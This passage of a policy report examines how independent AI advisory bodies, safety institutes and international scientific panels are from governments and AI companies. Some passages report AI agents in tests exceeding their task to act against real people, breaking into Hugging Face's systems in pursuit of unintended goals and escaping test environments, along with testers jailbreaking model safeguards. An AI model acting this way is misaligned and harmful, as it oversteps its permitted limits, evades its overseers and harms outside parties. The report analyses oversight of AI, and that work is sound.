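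The governor might have signed SB 53 even without the report. The bill dropped the provision the industry had disliked most, a legal duty to prevent catastrophic harm. Leading developers had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so the law required little of them that they had not agreed to do. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

The report had the least effect where it recommended measures that companies had not already accepted. Late in the session, the legislature removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53, and the bill included no legal protection for independent evaluators. It also used a revenue threshold despite the group's doubts about thresholds based on company size. The panel did not fully support Newsom's veto, although his choice of Li could suggest that he wanted it to. Its report argued for several of the vetoed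 bill's main provisions.

### Councils in Britain, Ireland and Australia

Britain's first AI Council, set up in 2019, had one plausible success. In January 2021 it called for a national AI strategy, and the government published one that September. In its *AI Council Terms of Reference*, the government asked members to refer media requests about the council to the secretariat where possible, although they could still speak in a personal capacity. The government wound the council up in 2023.

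The newer Responsible AI Advisory Panel has the narrower task of advising on the government's own use of AI. According to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, it has an independent chair, Jeni Tennison of the campaign group Connected by Data, and 14 outside members. They include people from the Trades Union Congress, Lloyds Banking Group, the parenting site Mumsnet and two universities, but nobody who works for a leading AI developer. Critics say Canada's council lacks members of this kind, though the British panel advises on questions where less money is at stake.

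Ministers attend the panel's meetings, and Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, addressed the first one on 2 March 2026. Members can therefore advise ministers directly, without officials softening the advice, but they may also find it harder to tell a minister in person that a favourite project should stop. The promised minutes could show which effect is stronger if they record disagreements as well as topics.

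Ireland has given its AI Advisory Council more control over which questions it considers. The council's tasks are to answer the government's requests, carry out its own workplan and explain AI to the public (Oireachtas, 2024). Having its own workplan means it can raise subjects that ministers would rather avoid. There are still concerns about who sits on it. The Department of Enterprise's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council* lists OpenAI's head of privacy and data protection for the EU, where OpenAI has to comply with rules on which the council might advise.

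A temporary advisory group's work can quickly lose its political sponsor, as happened in Australia. In February 2024 the government appointed 12 experts to advise on safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, and that September it proposed ten mandatory "guardrails". Ed Husic, the minister behind the proposal, lost his post after the 2025 election. That December the re-elected government published a National AI Plan that relied mainly on existing laws instead.

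## How independent are AI safety institutes of governments and AI companies?

An AI safety institute is less vulnerable to a change of minister than Australia's expert group, because its staff are permanent. But a government pays and directs them, and in most countries a company can decide whether to give them access to its model before releasing it to the public.

### From access to publication

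A company gives the institute's staff access to a new model, usually through a connection to the company's computers. The staff set the model tasks related to serious risks, such as cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and compare the results with those of earlier models or human experts. They report privately to their government and to the company, which may fix the problems they found. They then publish some of the results.

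The version of a model that an institute receives affects what its tests can show. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block harmful answers. Tests with these safeguards in place show how easily a user could get round them, while tests without them show what the model could do for a user who succeeded. Three companies signed agreements with the US institute in May 2026 under which they may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

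| Step | What the company could do | What a government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Refuse, or hand over the model too late for thorough tests | Ask companies to hold the model back |
| Testing | Supply only the version with full safeguards | Limit the staff, the computing power or the subjects |
| Private report | Release the model without fixing the problem | Ignore the findings |
| Publication | Object that details are confidential | Stop, delay or reword the report |

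Outsiders normally see only what an institute publishes. If the institute publishes nothing about a model, they cannot tell whether nobody tested the model, the tests found no problem or somebody withheld the results.

### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 and is a directorate of the science ministry, according to its website, so its staff work for a minister. It cannot compel companies to share their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that changing this would take legislation. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, although it pays less than the companies do.

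The US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Officials set it up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says they provide for access to major new models before and after release, and that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then, officials had renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

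The US institute has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| Later names | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (autumn 2026) |
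| Place in government | Science ministry | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| How it gets unreleased models | Voluntary access | Voluntary agreements |
| Head in autumn 2026 | Henry de Zoete | The director of NIST, as acting head |

### What the new names changed

The British government dropped "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected to the exclusion of bias. Other critics saw the change as a gesture towards the US government, because Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris a few days earlier.

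This was a form of sponsor control, because a minister decided which questions the institute could study. The change seems to have affected its research only modestly. The institute had already worked mainly on cyber, chemical and biological risks, and after the change it still published a large study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people.

In the United States the mission changed more. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute in June 2025, he said that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. According to SSTI, an association that promotes regional innovation, he made the institute the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. Under the current mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, staff must also guard against "burdensome and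 unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which means that the people who test American companies' models are also supposed to defend those companies' interests abroad.

Some supporters of AI regulation still welcomed the 2025 change. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took the new focus on security and testing as a sign that the administration saw innovation and security as compatible. He asked Congress to give the institute enough money and authority to do the work. The institute's mission still includes tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But the focus areas NIST (2026) listed in a March presentation concerned spreading American AI, securing it and competing with China.

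Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes Trump's order that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The third name came from this order, but little else changed. The mission statement keeps much of its 2025 wording, with the new term substituted.

The 2025 mission suits the industry, but that alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which requires evidence that companies caused the change. Companies did lobby on the subject. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws, and it later asked for more money and support for the institute. However, the administration had campaigned against AI regulation and had its own reasons to rewrite the mission.

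### Who runs the US institute?

The US institute has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher, and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) reported that nobody had given a reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) identified NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head, a role he still held that November.

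The administration also took more control of what the institute publishes. In June 2026 it reportedly told staff to stop issuing public reports on what the leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). National security can justify some secrecy, since details of a model's hacking skills might help attackers, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a general conclusion about whether a model is safe. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped.

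By November, the institute's officials were also reporting to a White House office under a recent, informal arrangement, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics feared that this would lead officials to alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a sponsor that relies on an institute's findings also has more reason to control them.

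Staff who wanted to resist such pressure lost some written protection that August, when the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the department dropped commitments to protect data against suppression, delay or alteration. Senator Wyden's office (2026) raised the same concern and named NIST among the agencies that the public relies on for unbiased data. Both letters criticise the administration and deal mainly with census and economic statistics. A tester who objected to a change in an AI test result would now have fewer rules to cite, though the letters are not evidence that anyone has made such a change.

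### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". In early November, ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor them, so the US institute, which might have been expected to help enforce the accord, had no announced part in checking compliance.

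In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies will have to choose auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due. An auditor also has a reason to avoid offending the company that hired it. A government institute could reduce this problem by checking a sample of the auditors' work, although $10 million a year would not pay for much checking.

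The White House has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks. The council's members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, one of the companies that agreed to hire auditors.

### When Britain lost access

In September 2026 the British institute lost early access to some American models because the US government intervened. Earlier that month Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model only to certain US organisations, not to the institute. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British testers until US agencies had examined them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Ross Kelly, 2026) described this as the institute's second blow in a month.

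A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies". The first reason has some merit, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed their own, but that is also why Britain needed early access.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House's request, although it was not a legal order. Anthropic had reason to comply, because the US government had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and by July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding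 who gets access*.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The real gap was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report.

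The obstacle in this case was the US government, which neither appoints nor pays the British testers but has power over the companies whose models they test. Sponsor control and industry capture don't describe the case well, because the British government wanted the tests and both companies had let the institute test earlier models. Any institute outside the United States that depends on American models could have the same problem.

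Companies have also been slow to cooperate even when no government asked them to hold back. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most had not yet let the British institute do so.

### Unfavourable findings and repairs

The British and American institutes have published unfavourable reports about companies' models. Such reports should be rare if companies controlled the institutes, at least when the reports name the models. In May 2024 the British institute reported that five leading models, which it did not name, were all highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers when it should refuse. That November the two institutes published tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which testers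 got round the built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic continued to work with both institutes afterwards.

Companies have also changed their products after such tests. In September 2025 OpenAI said the US institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said it had restructured part of its safeguards after the US and British institutes found ways around them. The British institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to its ministry's annual report, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite.

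These repairs are good evidence of influence, because the companies would probably not have found all the flaws before users did. However, the companies and the ministry chose which successes to publicise, and a quick repair is a small concession. It would be stronger evidence if a company delayed a profitable release on an institute's advice. The repairs also don't show that the institutes influence the governments they were set up to advise.

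The British institute has been open about at least one failure. During a test of hacking skills, AI agents that its staff had connected to the internet went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute published a report on the incident in August 2026 and paused its most dangerous cyber tests. It had resumed most testing by 1 October, when the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) listed the changes it had made, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests. If the institute's ministry controlled all its publications for political advantage, it would have had good reason to suppress the August report.

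### American and Chinese models

The US institute has been more willing to publish criticism of Chinese models than of American ones. In September 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent for the American models used for comparison. These figures may well be right, but in the same press release Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the case for buying American, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

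The difference became more marked after the reported halt to publication in June 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June, about a week after news of the halt, and NIST still published an assessment of it. NIST's website also has an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April. The institute has continued to publish work on testing methods, and the public can comment on one draft until February 2027, according to NIST. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it wrote that the institute had stopped publishing its research. The halt seems to have mainly affected the reports that American companies would care about.

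The public learns least about the models that most Americans use, though part of this difference has innocent explanations. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so officials can test them without signing a confidentiality agreement or risking the loss of future access. The mission statement also asks for assessments of adversaries' systems.

The British institute tested the same two Chinese models and found that they were about as good at hacking as leading closed models (ones the public cannot download) released four to seven months earlier. That gap was narrower than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Researchers could directly compare the two institutes' results where they ran similar tests. If the American institute consistently rated Chinese models lower than the British one did on the same tasks, that would be better evidence of political bias than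 the tone of a press release.

### Staff who come from the companies

The British and American institutes have both recruited from the companies whose models they test. The British one hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI for senior technical posts. The American one hired Paul Christiano, who had led a safety research team at OpenAI. The American institute also takes guest researchers and works with non-profit groups, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

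People have also moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, announced its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025.

None of these moves shows that a company received favourable treatment. The agreements Kelly announced gave the government access it had lacked, and few people outside the companies knew how to test the largest models when the institutes began. Testers who hope for a job at a company may still soften their reports about it. Researchers can look for such effects in drug committees because their votes are public, but nobody outside an AI safety institute can see which tester wrote which finding or how a draft changed.

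### Japan and South Korea

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries. Japan's institute, which opened in February 2024, is part of a public agency that promotes information technology, and several ministries and agencies oversee it together. It has concentrated on guidance for companies, for example on how to test their own systems. Shared oversight makes it harder for a single minister to redirect the institute's work, but it may also mean that no minister will defend it.

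South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within a state-funded electronics research institute. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis that a minister could not abolish with an announcement. The Act also requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks and to report the results to the science ministry. The Korean government can therefore learn something about a model even if the developer has no agreement with the institute, although the information comes from the developer's own tests.

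### What voluntary access costs

Supporters of voluntary access can point out that it has given governments information that few laws yet entitle them to. Britain began testing unreleased models within months of deciding to try, whereas the EU adopted its AI Act more than three years after the Commission proposed it. Engineers who want the tests to succeed can also explain odd results or suggest where to look for problems, which they might not do if they were only obeying a legal demand to hand over the model.

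Testers who can lose their access to a company's models have a reason to be careful about what they publish, even if no one pressures them. Suppose an institute expects to test ten of a company's models, and each test leads the company to repair one serious flaw. After the first test, the staff consider publishing a damaging report, but they think there is a 30 per cent chance that the company would then refuse the other nine tests. Publishing would therefore lead to 2.7 fewer repairs on average (0.3 × 9), and staff who cared only about public safety would publish only if they expected the report to do more good than those repairs. If the company could not refuse the tests, publishing would not reduce the number of repairs.

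A company that refuses also gives up free testing by specialists, and journalists may ask what it is hiding. This probably explains why Anthropic kept working with both institutes after they published the results on Claude. The bargain is weakest for the findings that a government most needs to hear, which are those that would hurt the company more than the bad publicity from refusing, for example because they could delay an important release.

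Access to a model before release also misses much of what happens later. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie et al. (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigations and AI safety about how to detect AI systems that escape human control. They conclude that current practice concentrates on laboratory tests and neglects systems already in use. They propose an international monitoring body, independent of developers and funded from outside the industry, that would rely mainly on public traces such as transcripts that users post. Safety institutes would help it obtain data that companies keep private. A company could not shut such a body out entirely, but the body could not replace early testing, because public traces of a model appear only once people use it.

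Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest another way for the British institute to rely less on early access. Several other national institutes already use its free testing software, Inspect, and the institute could also help British testing firms to grow and advise the government on what to require when hiring them. They acknowledge that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. It would also give the institute an interest in the commercial success of firms whose standards it helped to set.

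## Can scientific panels on AI be independent and still be heard?

An AI safety institute answers to one government, which can rename it, change its tasks or stop it from publishing. A scientific panel that advises many governments is harder for any one of them to control, but none of them has to act on its findings.

Three bodies now review the evidence on advanced AI for more than one country. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for the *International AI Safety Report*, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February 2026. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to help enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

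| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments and international bodies nominate advisers, who do not write the report | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | The European Commission, after an open call |
| Who controls the text | The chair and the writing team | The 40 members | The members, but the Commission assigns most tasks |
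| Ties to AI companies | Companies comment on drafts | Members must disclose conflicts | Members may not work for an AI provider during their term |
| Scope | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses | General-purpose models and enforcement of the AI Act |
| Link to a decision | Governments present it at AI summits | It informs a yearly UN meeting on AI | It can send alerts, which officials must evaluate |

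Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. At least ten of the 60 people listed in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 safety report. Some overlap is unavoidable because few people know this subject well. But if two of these bodies give the same warning, governments should not count it as two independent opinions. For example, the safety report and the UN panel's first report describe the same dilemma, that clear evidence of a danger may arrive too late for governments to act on it.

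### Choosing the experts

The UN panel had the most political start. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) passed without a vote. Six months later, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

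The panel has broad support, but not from the government with the most power over the leading AI companies. Ukraine abstained because of a Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. All members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their employers or countries, but this offers less protection to an expert whose government could end their career.

Governments have a smaller part in the safety report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The published list includes China, India and the EU but not the United States. Britain has the closest connection, because its AI Security Institute supplies nine of the 14 people in the secretariat. The other five work at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. A separate team of more than 30 people wrote the report, a task that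 many Norwegian secretariats do themselves. Bengio and colleagues state that this team had full discretion over the report.

The European Commission has more control over its panel. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), it appoints the members for two years, then appoints a chair and vice-chair on the members' recommendation. Each country in the EU or the wider European Economic Area should have one to three members, if it has suitable applicants. The Commission may dismiss members for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality, but not for giving unwelcome advice. It could, however, decline to renew a critic's term.

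### Should a panel eliminate conflicts of interest or manage them?

The AI Act requires the panel's members to be independent of AI providers. It also tells the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, to "actively manage" potential conflicts of interest. In September 2024 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, wrote to the Commission that managing these conflicts would be impossible. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who says that conflict of interest "cannot be managed" and "must be eliminated". It argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly.

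ICCL also cited a March 2024 ruling in which the EU's highest court sided with a drug company, D&A Pharma, in a dispute over the impartiality of experts who reviewed its medicine. An AI company could use the same argument to overturn a decision based on the panel's advice, so a strict rule would protect the Commission's decisions as well as the panel's reputation.

The drawbacks of a strict conflict-of-interest rule depend on what counts as a conflict. The Commission's rule bars anyone who, at any time during the term, is employed by an AI provider or has a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must also publish a declaration of interests, including relevant facts about close relatives. The rule does not exclude former employees, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. It also does not expressly cover people whose employers have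 contracts with AI companies, for example to test models before release, although they would have to declare any interest that others might reasonably question.

ICCL expected the Commission to find enough impartial experts easily, since the EU and its member states fund so many academics. The Commission filled all 60 seats under its own rule. But a rule that also excluded everyone whose laboratory had taken money or computing power from an AI company would be much harder to meet. ICCL's own letter quotes Jonathan Kanter, then a senior US antitrust official, who said that in many fields it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert".

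In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended that the UN keep people with current ties to industry or government off the main expert committee, but allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. A separate council of companies would meet the committee at least three times a year. They argued that industry professionals know more than anyone else about what AI systems can do, and might share more of that knowledge in regular meetings.

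The UN asks members of its AI panel only to disclose their conflicts of interest. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. These four could have more power than their number suggests if the panel wants every member to endorse its reports. In the EU's earlier expert group, a few determined objectors apparently got the term "red lines" removed.

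The safety report draws on companies' knowledge without giving them control of the text. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed a draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept. This seems better than either excluding companies or giving them seats on the panel, as long as the writers can tell corrections from self-interested arguments. Readers could judge that if the team published the comments with its replies, as the IPCC does.

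ICCL suggested something similar for the EU. If the Commission could not find enough experts without conflicts of interest, it could put those with conflicts on the AI Act's advisory forum, which represents companies and civil society. They could then give their views without taking part in decisions about alerts.

### How close should governments be?

The negotiators who designed the UN's AI panel disagreed about whether governments should have a say in its work, as they do at the IPCC, where governments approve each summary line by line. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence over the panel.

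Morse and colleagues, who work with the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposed a compromise while the talks were under way:

- The General Assembly would elect 40 member states to a council for three-year terms.
- The council would approve a committee of 15 to 20 experts from a list proposed by the secretary-general.
- The experts would draft a yearly report, and their text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it.
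- Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent.
- The council would approve the finished report, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus.

The compromise would have protected the experts better from isolated objectors than from an organised bloc. Deleting a sentence would have required two-thirds of the 40 states, or 27 votes, so one hostile government could not have done it alone, though it might have under a consensus rule. But the final report would also have needed 27 votes in favour, so 14 states could have rejected it. A group of that size could have used the threat of rejection to demand changes that it could never have won in a direct vote.

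Morse and colleagues expected governments to publicise and use a report more if they had approved it. That is plausible, but approval does not guarantee support. The United States, for example, approved the IPCC's 2018 report but did not support it.

The General Assembly gave the UN panel no council of states, so no government approves what the panel writes. It also did not set most of the panel's procedures, which Oweke attributes to governments' failure to agree on them. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to work out the rules themselves, for a group that meets mostly online and whose members mostly have little experience of the UN.

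Governments also tried to protect the panel from the UN's agencies, which compete for mandates and money. According to Oweke, they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to provide the secretariat alone. The head of that office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. Whether this holds in practice will depend on who drafts the text, since the panel's 40 part-time members may come to rely on full-time staff.

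### Speed and neutral language

The UN panel could work fast because it had no governments to consult. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report 120 days later, on 1 July, whereas an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. Speed matters in this field because findings go out of date quickly. According to the safety report in February, AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. That summer, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

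The UN panel responded with a short brief on 21 September. It concluded that the incident had combined three conditions that researchers had warned about: a goal that the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel warned that stopping this incident did not ensure that more capable systems could be controlled, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. It released the brief in an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders would have it while in New York. Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports, so an error in one could damage the panel's credibility just when governments are paying attention.

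The UN's scientific panel is independent of governments but is still drawn to neutral wording. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's July report defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. Salvaggio sees this as part of a trend in official definitions since 2019, and argues that the omission is itself a political choice, because policies that borrow the definition may overlook who is responsible.

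The criticism applies more to the definition than to the whole report. Salvaggio acknowledges that the report also says decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm. No government had the power to strike out a sentence, so the forty experts may have settled on inoffensive language themselves because they wanted a common text. Or they may have started from existing definitions that governments had negotiated. Only the drafts could show which happened.

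### Have governments used the International AI Safety Report?

The safety report makes no policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for governments as different as China, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom to take part, since none has to accept a policy it dislikes. It also makes the report's influence hard to measure, because researchers can't compare recommendations with what governments later did.

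The 2026 International AI Safety Report opens with forewords by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. Narayan promises to showcase the report at a summit in India the month it was published, and mentions Britain's AI Security Institute. Vaishnaw calls for fair access to computing power and data. Each minister used the report's standing to support an existing priority. This is legitimation, and it does not show that either government changed a policy.

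A citation in an official document is slightly better evidence. California's 2025 report on frontier AI cites the first edition of the safety report. However, two of the academics who drafted the Californian report, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, are also in the writing group for the 2026 safety report, and would have known most of the research anyway. The safety report may therefore influence policy mainly through its contributors, who carry its ideas to other panels. Counting citations would miss much of this influence, and would credit the report with some ideas that its contributors already held.

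A report's choice of subjects can also influence governments, even if the report makes no recommendations. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. Britain's institute, which supplies most of the secretariat, had stopped working on bias a year earlier at a minister's direction. The omissions could be a sign of sponsor control, but Bengio and colleagues give a reasonable explanation: the evidence on these newer risks is especially uncertain, and the UN panel covers the wider subjects.

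### What followed the UN panel's warnings?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* was written for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which governments held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Delegates had five days to read it. The panel issued the summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. The timing allowed governments to use the report in Geneva, but it is not evidence that they did. A better test of its influence would be whether the positions governments took there differed from those they had prepared before its release on 1 July.

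Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November Secretary-General Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The panel's two warnings gave him scientific support for this but probably not the idea, since in 2023 he had already backed a proposal for an international AI agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy. In Boswell's terms, he could use the panel's work to substantiate a position he already held.

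The Hugging Face incident also makes the panel's influence hard to isolate. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a Financial Times report that the EU had renewed its push for global AI rules. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, cited the incident as a reason to pursue them through the UN and other forums. Officials might have reacted to the break-in the same way if no panel had studied it, but the panel may have influenced what they think caused it. Officials who blame only poor cybersecurity will ask for better security, whereas the panel also blamed training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Rules that addressed those methods would be stronger evidence of the panel's influence.

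### The EU panel's alerts

Unlike the other two bodies, the EU panel has a legal power to refer concerns to a regulator. Its members can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. They can also send one if they think a model meets the Act's test for systemic risk. A model is presumed to meet that test if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

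An alert goes through four steps:

1. The members decide by a majority of the whole panel, so at least 31 of the 60 must agree.
2. They send the AI Office the relevant facts and their reasons.
3. The office has two weeks to decide whether to act, counted from when it has all the information it asks for.
4. It then either uses its powers, for example to demand documents or evaluate the model, or closes the alert.

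artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert can lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. But the Commission does not have to do anything beyond evaluating the alert. The regulation does not even require the AI Office to give reasons for closing one, although it must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information. The regulation's list of documents to publish includes the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but does not mention alerts. The office could therefore close an alert without the public ever learning about it.

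Officials also control much of the evidence the members would need. A request for a company's internal documents needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 people, and must come from a member whom officials have appointed to lead a task. The AI Office can refuse a request it finds unnecessary or disproportionate. The office and the Commission's research centre jointly provide the secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its own rules of procedure. Still, members may start work on an alert without permission and can base it on public information.

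The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the AI Office gained its full powers to enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the scientific panel's alerts to monitor models during that year. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months.

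The panel's first real work responded to that year's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape while their developers are still testing them. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about loss of control and whether people can still monitor what new models are doing.

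The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* adds that members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, a subject of the October meeting.

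This is modest but specific evidence of influence, because members' questions went into a legal request that the companies had to answer. The panel did not need to issue an alert to have this influence. The Commission's account of the panel's work up to 25 November 2026 does not mention one, and members were still deciding which subjects to study first. The power to issue alerts may matter even if members seldom use it, since the AI Office has a reason to listen to people who could formally ask it to act. An alert about OpenAI or Anthropic would now add little, because the office is already investigating both. The power would matter more if the panel issued an alert about a model that the Commission preferred to leave alone, for instance because the model came from a European company or because action might provoke the US government.

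## Which design choices decide what a panel becomes?

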